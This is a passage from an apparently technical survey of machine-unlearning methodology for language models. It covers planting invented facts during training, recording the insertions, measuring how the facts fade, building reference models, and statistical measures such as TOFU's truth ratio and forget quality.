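for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, an experiment should give the same results alone as in any company. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take over a thousand full runs, so Bordt and Pawelczyk used their 100-step runs instead. In each, they added the data from one experiment and measured the results of the others, and in a final run they added everything together.

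They found no significant effect of any experiment on another. The test seems able to detect such effects, because training a checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. But 100 steps is a small part of a 100,000-step run, so the test could miss an influence that builds up slowly.

Wei and colleagues checked whether different kinds of planted text interfere with one another by fully training three more models with 1 billion weights. They planted only copyright-related texts in one, only personal information in another and only test questions in the third. Each model performed like the main perturbed model on the kind of text it had received. This is good evidence that the biographies, for example, don't affect memory of the book passages. The comparison doesn't test whether biographies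 affect one another, and the Hubble biographies did, since training on some made the held-out ones more probable. Two sets of biographies made from the same template, one planted early and the other late, therefore shouldn't be treated as independent experiments.

### What to record

A planting experiment needs a record detailed enough for someone else to work out what the model had read at any step:

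- the exact text of every copy and the step at which the model read it
- the random seeds and the resulting order of all the training data, including the ordinary text
- the learning rate at each step
- the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past weight adjustments that the training algorithm uses to choose the next one
- the software versions and the hardware
- checkpoints from before the first copy and after the last

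A seed alone may not reproduce the training order, because a different version of the software may use it to generate a different order. Wei and colleagues therefore publish files that link each position in the training order to the tokens the model trained on there, along with a checksum to verify that a downloaded corpus is intact. With these files, a researcher can calculate the step at which the model trained on a given copy. If a biography is in sequence 12,300,000, dividing by 1,024 sequences per step gives 12,011.7, so the model trained on it during step 12,012.

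The record should also include the order of the ordinary text. When Bordt and Pawelczyk shuffled their data differently and trained for ten steps, the loss appeared to change more than it did when they kept the order and added all ten experiments.

Resuming training without the optimizer state initially adjusts the weights differently from an uninterrupted run. Allegro Lab, the research group that hosts the Hubble project, has released the optimizer states along with the intermediate checkpoints. A packaged copy of the training software is also available, but Wei and colleagues warn that continuing the training is tricky on hardware unlike theirs.

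Checkpoints are most useful when they are timed to match the insertions. Wei and colleagues tested checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The second quarter of training begins at step 12,000, so the checkpoint from that step captures the model that received its facts in that quarter just before the insertions began. The main perturbed models have no such checkpoint, because even their first few steps contain dozens of planted texts. An experimenter can still find a checkpoint from before the first copy of a particular biography, but by then the model may have been trained on thousands of others.

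Checkpoints 2,000 steps apart are also too sparse for studying single exposures, because a text with 16 copies in a quarter will usually have two or three between one checkpoint and the next. An experimenter who saves a checkpoint immediately after a copy should save another a little later, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model's loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it.

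### Errors that spoil the record

Near-duplicates can make the record of insertions wrong even when every insertion went as planned. Many examples in ELLie, a Hubble dataset that tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. The check for duplicates missed this, and random assignment gave some examples with the same first sentence 16 copies and others none. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the supposedly unseen examples correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unusable for studying how memory depends on the number of copies and the size of the corpus. Assigning the same number of copies to all the texts in a related group would have prevented the problem.

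A model may also be able to reproduce a text after exact copies of it are removed from the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 passages that the original OLMo model could complete word for word, and replaced every training sequence containing them. The retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of the passages. Many were software licences and other standard text, so similar versions probably remained in the data. Invented biographies are less likely to have this problem, but it can still affect a planted fact that uses stock phrases.

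Truncation makes the recorded number of copies too high, because a program that counts insertions records a cut copy as a full one. If Wei and colleagues had let planted texts fall across the boundaries between sequences, as ordinary documents can, about one copy in twenty would have been cut, since the average planted text is about 98 tokens long. For a 1,000-token document, nearly half the copies would be cut. Dora Sloan's biography gives her surname only at the beginning, so the second part of a cut copy would link her email address and identifier only to the name Dora.

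Paraphrasing can cause a similar error by dropping details. For their models trained on paraphrases, Wei and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each biography as many times as it was due to appear. They accepted a version only if a program found every personal detail in it. Without such a check, a biography might appear 16 times but its birth date only 13 times.

Synthetic data can reintroduce a planted fact after its last recorded insertion. If a developer uses the exposed model to write practice questions for later training, some might mention Dora Sloan, perhaps in wording that a search for the original biography would miss. The recorded exposure count would then be too low, and a reference model trained on the same questions would no longer be never-exposed.

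Bordt and Pawelczyk had to prevent a simpler leak between experiments. Some of their other experiments added spare web text, which might have contained the passages they had removed, so they searched all the inserted data for those passages. Searching synthetic text for invented names and random identifiers would also catch the most obvious leaks, but it is safer to generate that text with a model that has never seen the planted facts.

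## Checking when the facts were learned and how fast they fade

A record of insertions shows when a model trained on a planted fact, but not when it learned the fact or whether it still knew the fact at the end of training. An experimenter has to check both before trying to remove anything. Otherwise a removal method could get credit for deleting a fact that the model never learned or had already forgotten.

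### Why learning takes longer than insertion

Part of the delay arises because the optimizer keeps running averages of past adjustments, so a text continues to affect the weights for some time after the step that contained it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues planted the Fictional Knowledge texts and looked for each text's peak effect within 50 steps. After 50 steps, a text's share of the running average has shrunk to about half a per cent.

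A model can rarely state a fact after training on only one copy of it. Each copy makes the answer a little more probable. Some of that gain fades before the next copy, and the rest accumulates. The step at which the fact counts as learned therefore depends on how probable the experimenter requires the answer to be.

The delay can be much longer when a model trains from scratch on many facts of the same kind. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies. It soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the best level possible without knowledge of individual people, before it began to connect names with details. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

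During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts a detail. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models store partial knowledge while their accuracy stays flat. So the first few copies may have had an effect even if the experimenter sees no improvement.

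### Four ways to test for a fact

The most sensitive measure is the log-probability of the answer, written ℓ below, which is the same sum over the answer's tokens that appears in the training loss. With natural logarithms, ℓ is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. This measure can detect learning long before the model gives the answer. Wei and colleagues found that, in one of the larger Hubble models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly improved the loss on it, but a test of word-for-word reproduction detected nothing until there were 16 copies.

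Exact recall is the share of prompts for which the model reproduces the planted text exactly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave models the beginning of a document about an invented event and checked whether they produced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never did this before training, or for documents left out of training, so success is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. But the model may have learned only a string of words.

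Asking the model to recall a fact in new wording is a better test of knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues kept some sentence templates for each person out of training and tested the model only on those.

The hardest test requires the model to combine the fact with something else it knows. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked, for example, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded answers strictly, for the right conclusion, and leniently, for at least mentioning the relevant fact. Models trained on one repeated statement of each fact scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading. For models trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, the difference was 3 or 4 points. A model can therefore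 fail to combine a fact with other knowledge even when it can state the fact. An evaluator who asked only combination questions after removal could mistake this failure for forgetting.

### The rise and fall after each exposure

Chang and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at three stages, after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer state and kept the original data, apart from 120 planted texts. Forty of these texts appeared ten times each in identical wording, another 40 appeared ten times each in different wordings, and the last 40 appeared once. Repetitions came 100 steps apart. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without planted text. After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the answers to their 1,800 test sentences.

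The answers became more probable soon after each exposure, then less probable again. The rise was largest for sentences taken directly from the text, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several facts. Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups were at a similar level about 1,000 steps after the final copy. With reworded copies, the model did almost as well on new phrasings as on the original ones. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints from late in pretraining gained no more than early ones.

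To measure fading, the researchers calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ before insertion) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before insertion)

When they plotted R against the logarithm of t, the points lay close to a straight line. For the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model, tested on the original wording of texts it had trained on in identical copies, the fitted figures give approximately

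R(t) = 0.25 · log₁₀(25,000 / t)

After 100 steps, 60 per cent of the gain is left, and after 1,000 steps, 35 per cent. The gain falls by another 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in steps, and is gone after about 25,000 steps. For reworded copies, it is gone after about 56,000 steps.

These endpoints are far beyond the 1,500 steps that the researchers observed. The researchers call the relationship a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a logarithmic curve. A logarithmic curve reaches zero and a power law never does, so the claim that a fact eventually disappears completely depends partly on the choice of curve.

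A longer experiment gives the curve some support. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of inserted documents, most of them only once. They compared this run with the developers' own, which had the same data order but lacked those documents. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so their first measurement came on average 495 steps after the insertion. The right-hand column below therefore starts the curve from Chang and colleagues 495 steps after insertion.

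| Steps since the document appeared | Share of first measured gain left, Banaei and colleagues | Share predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The agreement is surprisingly good, and some of it is probably luck, since the models, batch sizes and learning rates all differed.

*ForgetBench* (2026) summarises forgetting with a half-life, the number of editing steps it takes for a model's accuracy on edited facts to fall to half its initial level. A half-life describes a logarithmic curve badly, so several points on the curve are more useful. On the curve above, half of the gain disappears in 250 steps, but the next quarter takes another 2,250.

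Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, not the text the models generated. A model could keep a third of the gain and still never produce the answer.

### Facts planted early and late

In the Hubble timing runs, Wei and colleagues confined the planted texts to one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them, though earlier checkpoints show that it had memorised them and then lost them once the copies stopped. A model given the texts only in the last quarter had memorised and reproduced more of them by the end of training than a model that received the same number of copies throughout. An experimenter who planted facts in the first quarter and tested removal methods on the final model would have almost nothing to remove.

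Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps of their run initially gained 0.084 nats per token, while those inserted after step 20,000 gained only 0.022 because the learning rate was falling towards zero. The early documents kept 21 per cent of their gain to the end and the late ones kept 82 per cent, which left both with about 0.018 nats per token. Someone who looked only at the last checkpoint would therefore see no sign that the model had lost most of what it learned early on.

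In Hubble the two effects didn't cancel. The learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so late copies still had a substantial effect. The Hubble models also started from random weights, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that models retain little from data seen before the plateau ends. Either could explain why the models retained so little of the texts inserted in the first quarter of training, but nobody has tested these explanations on the Hubble models. The advantage of late training may extend to real facts. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights learned the largest share of such facts in its last 20,000 steps.

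Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training. This seems a sensible precaution, but it isn't a substitute for removal. They point out that their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

### Claims that contradict common knowledge

Some kinds of fact fade faster than others. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd claims, each in about 200 wordings. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus on a space toilet 79 million years ago. Each claim had a mundane counterpart that used the same unusual keywords in a sensible passage, and a scrambled counterpart with the words in random order.

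The researchers inserted these texts, one claim at a time, while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B for 10,000 to 15,000 steps on an ordinary set of instructions and responses. They tracked how often the model predicted the keywords from the words before them. The model still predicted the absurd claims' keywords 10,000 steps after the last copy, but by then it had largely forgotten the mundane and scrambled versions. Ten copies of an absurd claim were enough for it to retain some keywords that long.

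This is a little surprising, because one might expect the model's other knowledge of mammals to weaken the claim. Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes from learning a claim had almost nothing in common with those from the fine-tuning task, so further fine-tuning may not have affected the claim. Explaining why the mundane versions faded would require the same comparison for them.

The result is tentative, partly because it rests on only five claims. The paper describes how the researchers produced 200 wordings of the absurd claims, but doesn't describe any rewording of the mundane ones. If the model saw identical copies of the mundane versions, that alone might have made them fade faster. The 10,000 steps were also a small amount of training, because most of these runs used two examples per step. The model therefore saw about 20,000 examples, as many as Chang and colleagues used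 in ten steps.

Absurd claims also spread to unrelated answers. After learning the one about Uranus, the model used the number 79 for the running speed of mammals. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 1,320 texts, found that this happened mainly when the model had initially given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand. A test for a planted claim should therefore include unrelated questions that the same word could answer. If "79" becomes just as probable for those, the model may have learned to favour the number without learning when mammals arrived.

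### Telling fading from removal

All these models lost planted facts without anyone trying to remove them. Most removal methods also include some ordinary training on the retain set, which may itself cause some of the forgetting attributed to the method. A continued-training control, a copy of the exposed model trained further on ordinary data with no attempt at removal, measures how much forgetting ordinary training causes.

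Suppose an experimenter measures the log-probability of one planted answer in four models. (The figures are invented.)

| Model | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-insertion checkpoint | −9 | 0.01% |
| Exposed model | −2 | 13.5% |
| Continued-training control | −5 | 0.7% |
| Model after removal | −8 | 0.03% |

The answer's log-probability is 6 nats lower in the model after removal than in the exposed model. The control lost 3 nats through further training alone, so only the drop from −5 to −8 is due to the removal method. Without the control, we would overestimate the method's effect by a factor of two.

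A test of exact recall could mislead even more. An answer with a probability of 0.7 per cent is unlikely to be the model's top answer, so the control would probably fail the test too. Evaluators could then attribute the failure entirely to the method, even though ordinary training was enough to cause it.

The subtraction works only if the control's further training uses the same retain examples, number of steps, batch size and learning rate as the ordinary training in the removal run. If the method trains only on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent does, there is no ordinary training to match, so the exposed model is the fairer comparison.

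How much a model forgets can depend heavily on the data it is trained on next. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one invented fact and then ten others. The model answered only 8 or 9 per cent of questions about the original fact correctly when the later facts came as repeated statements, but 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of earlier ones, but that fine-tuning on people it already knew did not. A retain set full of new invented people could therefore cause much of the forgetting by itself.

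Batch size also affects how fast facts fade. When Chang and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth, the projected point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Measured in training steps, it fell much less, from about 25,000 to 11,000.

The control also needs several checkpoints, because forgetting can reverse, and a single measurement at the lowest point would look like permanent loss. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two groups of invented people and then only on new people, whose details resembled those of one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never appeared again, and then slowly declined. In a simplified model, the researchers traced the collapse to a shift in the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts without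 erasing them. Later training undid much of the shift.

Facts can also leave a trace after a model stops answering questions about them. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier. In the median case, the model kept 69 per cent of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. So even if the control and the model after removal both fail to answer, an evaluator still needs to compare the probabilities they assign to the statement.

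It helps to wait until forgetting slows before trying to remove the facts. On the curve fitted earlier, the model naturally loses 40 per cent of the gain during a 100-step removal run that begins at the peak. If the run begins 1,000 steps later, the natural loss is only about 1 per cent of the original gain. But nearly two-thirds of the gain has gone by then, so the experimenter has to plant more copies at the start.

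### When to start a removal experiment

The following conditions would be a reasonable minimum. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the experimenter should set them before seeing any removal results.

1. At the pre-insertion checkpoint, the model does no better on the planted facts than on held-out ones.
2. In the exposed model, the log-probability of the planted answers has risen by at least 3 nats more than that of the held-out answers.
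3. The exposed model correctly recalls at least 80 per cent of the planted facts in phrasings that it never trained on.
4. Checkpoints show the gain beginning after the first recorded insertion. An earlier rise suggests a leak or an error in the record.
5. Over a period as long as the planned removal run, the continued-training control loses no more than a tenth of the gain that the exposed model had at the start, and several checkpoints agree on this.

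If the removal run lasted 100 steps, the facts that Chang and colleagues planted in identical copies would fail the fifth condition immediately after the last exposure. On the fitted curve, they would pass it 1,000 steps later.

The experimenter can start testing removal even if the model can't combine the planted fact with others, since many models can't do this even with facts they know well. But the experimenter should record which combination questions the exposed model answers correctly and leave out the others when judging removal.

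If some facts fail, the experimenter can drop them and report how many. The questions used to choose facts should differ from those used to measure removal. Some facts will pass by luck, and their scores would tend to fall on a second test with the same questions even if the model had not changed.

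## Building a never-exposed reference model and measuring distance from it

Once an exposed model has learned the planted facts and mostly stopped forgetting them, the experimenter needs a second model as a reference for what successful removal would look like. No reference model is perfect, because leaving facts out of training always changes something else too.

### Possible references

| Possible reference | What it shares with the exposed model | What else differs |
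|---|---|---|
| Model retrained without the forget set | Starting weights, ordinary data and the planted facts that should stay | Fewer training steps, or other text in place of the missing facts |
| Pre-insertion checkpoint | All training before the first planted fact | Lacks everything the exposed model learned later |
| Model trained with no planted facts | Ordinary data | Lacks the planted facts that should stay, and anything they teach about the others |

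A model retrained without the forget set is usually the best target, but the experimenter has to decide whether to fill the gap in the data. Removing a tenth of the TOFU authors leaves 3,600 question-answer pairs, so five passes in batches of 32 take about 560 steps instead of 625. Filling the gap with other text introduces a second difference between the models. For facts planted as sparsely as those in Hubble, either choice should matter little.

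Retraining can start from the checkpoint saved before the first planted fact, as in continued pretraining. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, call this kind of rewinding the most common approach to exact unlearning. The earlier the first planted fact appeared, the more training the experimenter must repeat. If it was in the first batch, that means the whole run.

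The pre-insertion checkpoint requires no extra training, but it is a poor target. In a TOFU experiment, it is the original Llama-2, which has not been trained on any of the 200 authors or on the style of the answers. A removal method that returned the exposed model to that state would also erase the facts about the 180 authors that it should have kept.

A model trained with no planted facts, such as a standard Hubble model, is an imperfect reference when an experimenter removes only some of them. Suppose the experimenter tries to remove half of the biographies from the matching perturbed model. The right reference would be a model trained on the other half. Wei and colleagues generated the biographies from a template, so training on that half would probably raise the probability the model assigns even to biographies it never saw. The standard model never learned the template, so compared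 with it, a method that removed exactly the right information could seem to have left some behind.

With any of these references, it helps to express a result as the share of the original gap that remains:

remaining gap = (score after removal − reference score) / (exposed score − reference score)

A value of 1 means that removal had no effect, 0 means that the model matches the reference, and a negative value means that it scores below the reference. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely Hubble models continued the planted biographies, on a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1. The exposed model scored 1.000 and the reference 0.119. After gradient ascent the score was 0.394, so about 31 per cent of the gap remained. On the planted book passages, the exposed model scored 0.197 and the reference 0.169, so there was almost nothing to remove.

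Hu and colleagues treat a score below 0.3 times the reference model's as severe over-removal. They could not apply this rule to RWKU because RWKU has no reference model.

### How far apart two references are

If a model scores slightly above its reference after removal, it could have residual knowledge, but two references trained with different random seeds might differ by just as much. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data.) *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) measures distance from a single retrained model, which used seed 42, so its distances include any peculiarities of that run. *AI Engram* (2026) also compares retrained image models with one another. These models don't reach a perfect similarity score, and their average similarity is a realistic ceiling for any removal method.

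The exposed model also has a seed, and this can matter more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each of several tasks and ran each removal method ten times on every one. If an experimenter trains I exposed models and runs the removal method J times on each, the variance of the average result is

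(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_removal / J)

Here σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_removal is the variance due to random choices during removal. Repeating removal on the same model shrinks only the second term. For a removal method called UNSIR, the two variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9, respectively. With these values, the average of ten removal runs on one model would have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten models.

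Another method's results had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds. Ten runs on the same model would not reveal this variation, because the method has no random steps and gives the same result each time. *SUPREME* (2026) found similar instability over ten seeds, again with image models. The gap between one method's results and those of retraining averaged 49 points, with a standard deviation of 34.

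Lanyon and colleagues found that retrained models usually vary much less than models after removal. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and language models could differ. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the fictional authors in about ten minutes, so checking this in small language models is quick.

The number of references limits how strong the evidence can be. If removal produced a model like the references, that model would have a one in k + 1 chance of being the most unusual of the group, where k is the number of references. An experimenter with one treated model therefore needs 19 references to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. It is more efficient to train five references and five exposed models, and apply the removal method to each exposed model. The probability that all five treated models would then score higher than all five references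 by chance is one in 252.

Few teams can afford to repeat pretraining this often. For biographies, the Hubble release offers a partial substitute, because three of its models with 1 billion weights never trained on any: the standard model, the one that received only copyright-related texts, and the one that received only test questions. These models presumably share most of their data order, so the differences between them would understate the effect of a new seed.

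### TOFU's three measures

Maini and colleagues proposed a measure called the truth ratio, which compares the probability of a true answer with that of false ones. GPT-4 reworded each true answer and wrote five false versions. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reworded true answer names historical fiction, and a false one names romance. If ã is the reworded true answer and â₁ to â₅ are the false ones, the truth ratio is

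R = [ (1/5) · Σ P(âᵢ | q)^(1/|âᵢ|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

The exponents convert the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. R uses a reworded true answer because training may have inflated the probability of the exact planted wording. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the false ones an average of 0.15, R is 0.25. With 0.3 and 0.27, R is 0.9, which means the true answer is only slightly more probable per token than the false ones.

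Forget quality compares these ratios in the model after removal and in the reference, which Maini and colleagues trained without the forget set. Let F_U(x) and F_R(x) be the shares of questions for which each model's ratio is at most x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions per model, the standard formula, which *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out, becomes

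p ≈ 2 · (e^(−nD²) − e^(−4nD²) + e^(−9nD²) − …)

Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to plain probabilities because two models that were never trained on the fictitious authors could still assign different probabilities to the same answers, for instance if their random seeds differed.

Model utility covers what the model should have kept. It combines three scores on each of three sets of questions: the retained fictional authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The scores are the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and max(0, 1 − R). Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine:

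MU = 9 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₉)

A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48 and the ordinary average is 0.81.

Later papers use the same names for different formulas, so their figures may not be comparable. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes a geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities, which gives less weight to one unusually plausible falsehood. *TULIP* calculates model utility from word overlap alone.

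### The results in 2024

Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. Two were gradient ascent and gradient difference. The third made the planted answers less likely while keeping the model's predictions on retained data close to their old values. The fourth trained the model to reply that it did not know.

When the target was 2 of the 200 authors, no method raised forget quality above 0.01 on Llama or 0.001 on Phi. Doubling the passes over the forget set from five to ten still left every method at or below 0.05 on Phi. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, some models reached high forget quality, but only after their utility had collapsed. One Llama model, asked what was next in Raven Marais's literary career, began a sentence about "Marais Marauders" and ended it with "running running running".

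Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may pass the forget-quality test, because it can give true and false answers similar probabilities, much as a reference does. A model with random weights clearly failed when they checked, though they had thought it might pass. Its p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set, probably because its ratios were all close to 1, while a real reference's ratios are more spread out. Forget quality can therefore catch some broken models, but it still needs to be paired with a utility score.

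### The same distance with more questions

A high p-value shows only that the test failed to find a difference, and with few questions the test will miss large ones. Suppose D is 0.15. With 40 questions per model, nD² is 0.9 and the formula gives p ≈ 0.76 (a common small-sample approximation gives 0.72). With 400 questions, nD² is 9 and p is about 0.0002.

| Questions per model | p-value when D = 0.15 | Smallest D with p below 0.05 |
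|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.76 | about 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.0002 | about 0.10 |

A researcher would call the first result excellent forgetting and the second a clear failure, although the two models are equally far from their references.

TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on it. Forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions a p-value of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of about 0.10. The same distance on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses for meaningful forgetting. The 0.99 also came from the training epoch with the highest forget quality, so some of it may be luck.

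Sample size affected the original paper too. Maini and colleagues compared the pre-insertion checkpoint with references trained on 99, 95 and 90 per cent of the authors, and got p-values of 0.165, 0.030 and 0.003. If the test used 40, 200 and 300 questions, these match distances of about 0.25, 0.145 and 0.147, so the distance was largest where the p-value was highest. (*Negative Preference Optimization* attributes a limit of 300 questions to the original setup.) Against the 95 and 90 per cent references, the checkpoint also failed the test at the 5 per cent level although it had not been trained on any planted facts, which is good evidence that it makes a poor target.

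The test is also more lenient than its p-values suggest, because it assumes two independent samples when both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, which tends to make D smaller. If the samples were independent, comparisons between equivalent models would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Maini and colleagues made six comparisons between references trained on different shares of the authors, and every p-value was above 0.76. The six comparisons overlap, so this result is not conclusive, but it is consistent with the shared questions making D smaller.

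Reporting D itself would avoid much of the trouble. The experimenter could measure D between pairs of reference models with different seeds, decide in advance how much larger a distance is acceptable, and use enough questions to detect a distance beyond that limit.

### Testing the measures on models with a known history

Experimenters can also use planted facts to test the measures themselves, because they know which models trained on the facts. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Only 30 of them had trained on the facts about 20 fictional authors.

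They varied the training data so that a measure could not succeed by recognising a style. Some of the models with the facts were trained on the original questions and answers, some on reworded answers, and some on biographies. The models without the facts were trained on the other 180 authors, either alone or together with wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities. They trained on each version of the data at five learning rates, with checkpoints after five and ten passes.

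Dorna and colleagues scored twelve measures by how well each separated models with the facts from models without them. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group ranks above one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Dorna and colleagues then applied the measures to about 400 models that had gone through removal, before and after two further changes. One change was rounding the weights to 4 bits. Rounding adds no knowledge, so if a measure detects more afterwards, it had missed some before. The other was brief retraining on the facts, a kind of recovery test. They left out models that had lost more than a fifth of their utility and those that a measure had not initially classed as forgetting.

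| Measure | Separating the groups | Stability after rounding | Stability after retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

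Extraction strength performed best overall. It depends on how much of the answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. Membership inference uses a model's loss to infer whether a text was in its training data. It separated the two groups well but was unstable after rounding.

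The small differences at the top of the second column probably mean little. With 60 models, each figure there has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the models were not fully independent because each training run supplied two checkpoints. A more important limitation is that the 30 models with the facts had not gone through removal. A measure that detects intact knowledge may still miss knowledge that removal has only hidden. The tests with rounding and retraining address this only indirectly, since nobody knows how much knowledge each of the 400 treated models kept.

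The twelve measures did not include forget quality. Dorna and colleagues also changed the truth ratio, defining it as the probability of a true answer divided by the combined probability of a true and a false answer. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the evaluation on a model that handles images as well as text, and included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test separated the two groups better than any other measure but was less stable than the truth ratio. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, did best overall. The ranking of measures evidently depends on the model and dataset, so an experimenter planting new kinds of fact should repeat the evaluation on those facts.

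### Removal as indistinguishability

All these measures look for particular traces of a fact. Brimhall and colleagues argue for a definition that does not depend on any particular trace. An adversary receives either the model after removal or a retrained reference, chosen at random, and must tell which it received. The adversary also has the exposed model, the training data, the forget set and the removal algorithm. Removal succeeds if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than chance. In a weaker version of the definition, the adversary can only query the model, and in a stronger one it can read the weights.

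The main argument for this definition is that any usable information left about the forget set would help an adversary identify the model. Researchers can design a method to do well on one published measure, but the definition covers every efficient test. Brimhall and colleagues applied their own tests to four published methods on a small image classifier and could distinguish the resulting models from retrained ones in all four cases.

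The definition also rules out removing too much. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on the fictional authors. When they ranked by low memorisation and high utility, gradient difference came first, well ahead of the reference. When they added membership-inference scores that compared each model with the reference, gradient difference came last. It had made the planted answers far less likely than they are in the reference, so the two models were easy to tell apart.

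However, the strict definition excludes some methods for reasons largely unrelated to knowledge. If a removal method has no random steps, an adversary can run it on the exposed model and check whether the result is identical to the model received. Retraining is random and would almost never produce exactly those weights, so the adversary can almost always tell a treated model from a retrained one, even if the treated model retains no knowledge of the facts. Brimhall and colleagues prove that a deterministic method can satisfy the definition only by reproducing the retrained model exactly. A looser alternative, certified removal, allows the probability of any outcome to differ by up to a factor of e^ε (about 1.11 when ε = 0.1), plus a small allowance δ.

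*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates closeness in weights from closeness in behaviour. Behaviour seems the more sensible basis for comparison here, since two reference models trained with different seeds can have very different weights and still give similar answers. But comparing behaviour covers only the prompts tested. Comparing internal representations, discussed in a later section, can find differences that those prompts miss.

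Yu and colleagues raise a deeper objection that a dataset alone does not determine what a retrained model would be like. In their experiments, removal changed a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by amounts that differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of its earlier training stages. They conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set. In a planting experiment, researchers can train the reference model in the recorded order, which makes the target clear, but a removal method that ignores the order may still miss it.

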